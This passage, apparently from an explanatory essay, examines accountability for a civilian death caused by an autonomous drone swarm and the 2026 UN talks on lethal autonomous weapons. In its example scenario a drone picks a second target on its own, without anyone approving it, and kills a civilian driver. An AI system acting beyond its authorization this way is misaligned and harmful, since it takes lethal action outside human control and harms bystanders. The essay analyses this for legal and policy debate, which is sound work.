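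He is probably right about prosecution, but "unforeseeably" can understate what a commander could foresee. In the valley, the commander couldn't foresee the attack on this truck but could foresee a substantial risk to the trucks as a group. That risk is a good reason to call the order reckless or to say that the commander took too few precautions. It doesn't prove that the commander meant to hit a civilian, so a court that required intent could acquit.

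Others contributed to the death too:

- The developers may have trained the recognition software on too few pictures of logging trucks.
- The designers chose to send a drone to a second target without asking anyone.
- The officials who authorized the swarm may have accepted tests that left out civilian traffic.

Each of these people might have acted reasonably, given what they knew. Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore wants enforceable obligations for states that field such weapons and liability for the companies that build them. State responsibility seems the most workable part of this proposal, because a state can owe compensation for what its forces did even if no court convicts anyone. Company liability is more difficult if the military changes the settings, retrains the recognition software or uses the swarm in conditions the company warned against.

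### The UN talks and groups of weapons

On September 4, 2026, after three years of work, the Geneva expert group adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems. Its description of these weapons covers "one or more weapons and technological components operating together," according to EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Between them, the parts must be able to find, choose and attack a target with deadly results, without a human operator stepping in.

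This description doesn't mention swarms, but "one or more weapons" is broad enough to include them. CNAS (2015) had already noted that a single weapon system can be spread across several platforms. But EJIL:Talk! points out that in a network, the parts that find, check and attack a target may change with the circumstances, so people can't always tell in advance which combination counts as the weapon. A swarm has this problem whenever drones join, drop out or take over one another's tasks.

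The group's chair also clarified that a system falls within the text's description if people choose a category of targets and the system decides which objects in it to attack, according to a United Nations transcript of the September 4 session. A "specific group of targets" is different because the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified it themselves, for example as a particular formation. The swarm in the valley would count as autonomous because the commander approved launchers in general. The answer would be less clear if the commander had picked out a particular tank formation that scattered before the drones arrived.

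The final text is weaker on prediction than earlier versions. The July draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that all four requirements, along with references to design and development, were cut from the final text after states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair said the text still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This requirement could cover a swarm's odds of hitting civilians, but it doesn't specify how good the estimate must be.

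Governments also interpret the requirement for human control differently. Russia told the September meeting that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes, and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Türkiye said that the text does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Austria regretted that the group had deleted important paragraphs, and it called for negotiations on a protocol.

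On November 21, 2026, governments agreed to further talks to develop new rules within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse."

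The negotiators could make the rules much more useful for swarms by specifying when a group of drones counts as one weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, proposed limiting how many engagements an autonomous weapon can carry out on its own. If the limit had been one engagement and the swarm had counted as a single weapon, the three drones in the valley could have dropped only one bomb between them, and B would have used it on launcher 1 before A reached the truck. If each drone had counted as its own weapon, the same limit would have allowed all three bombs.
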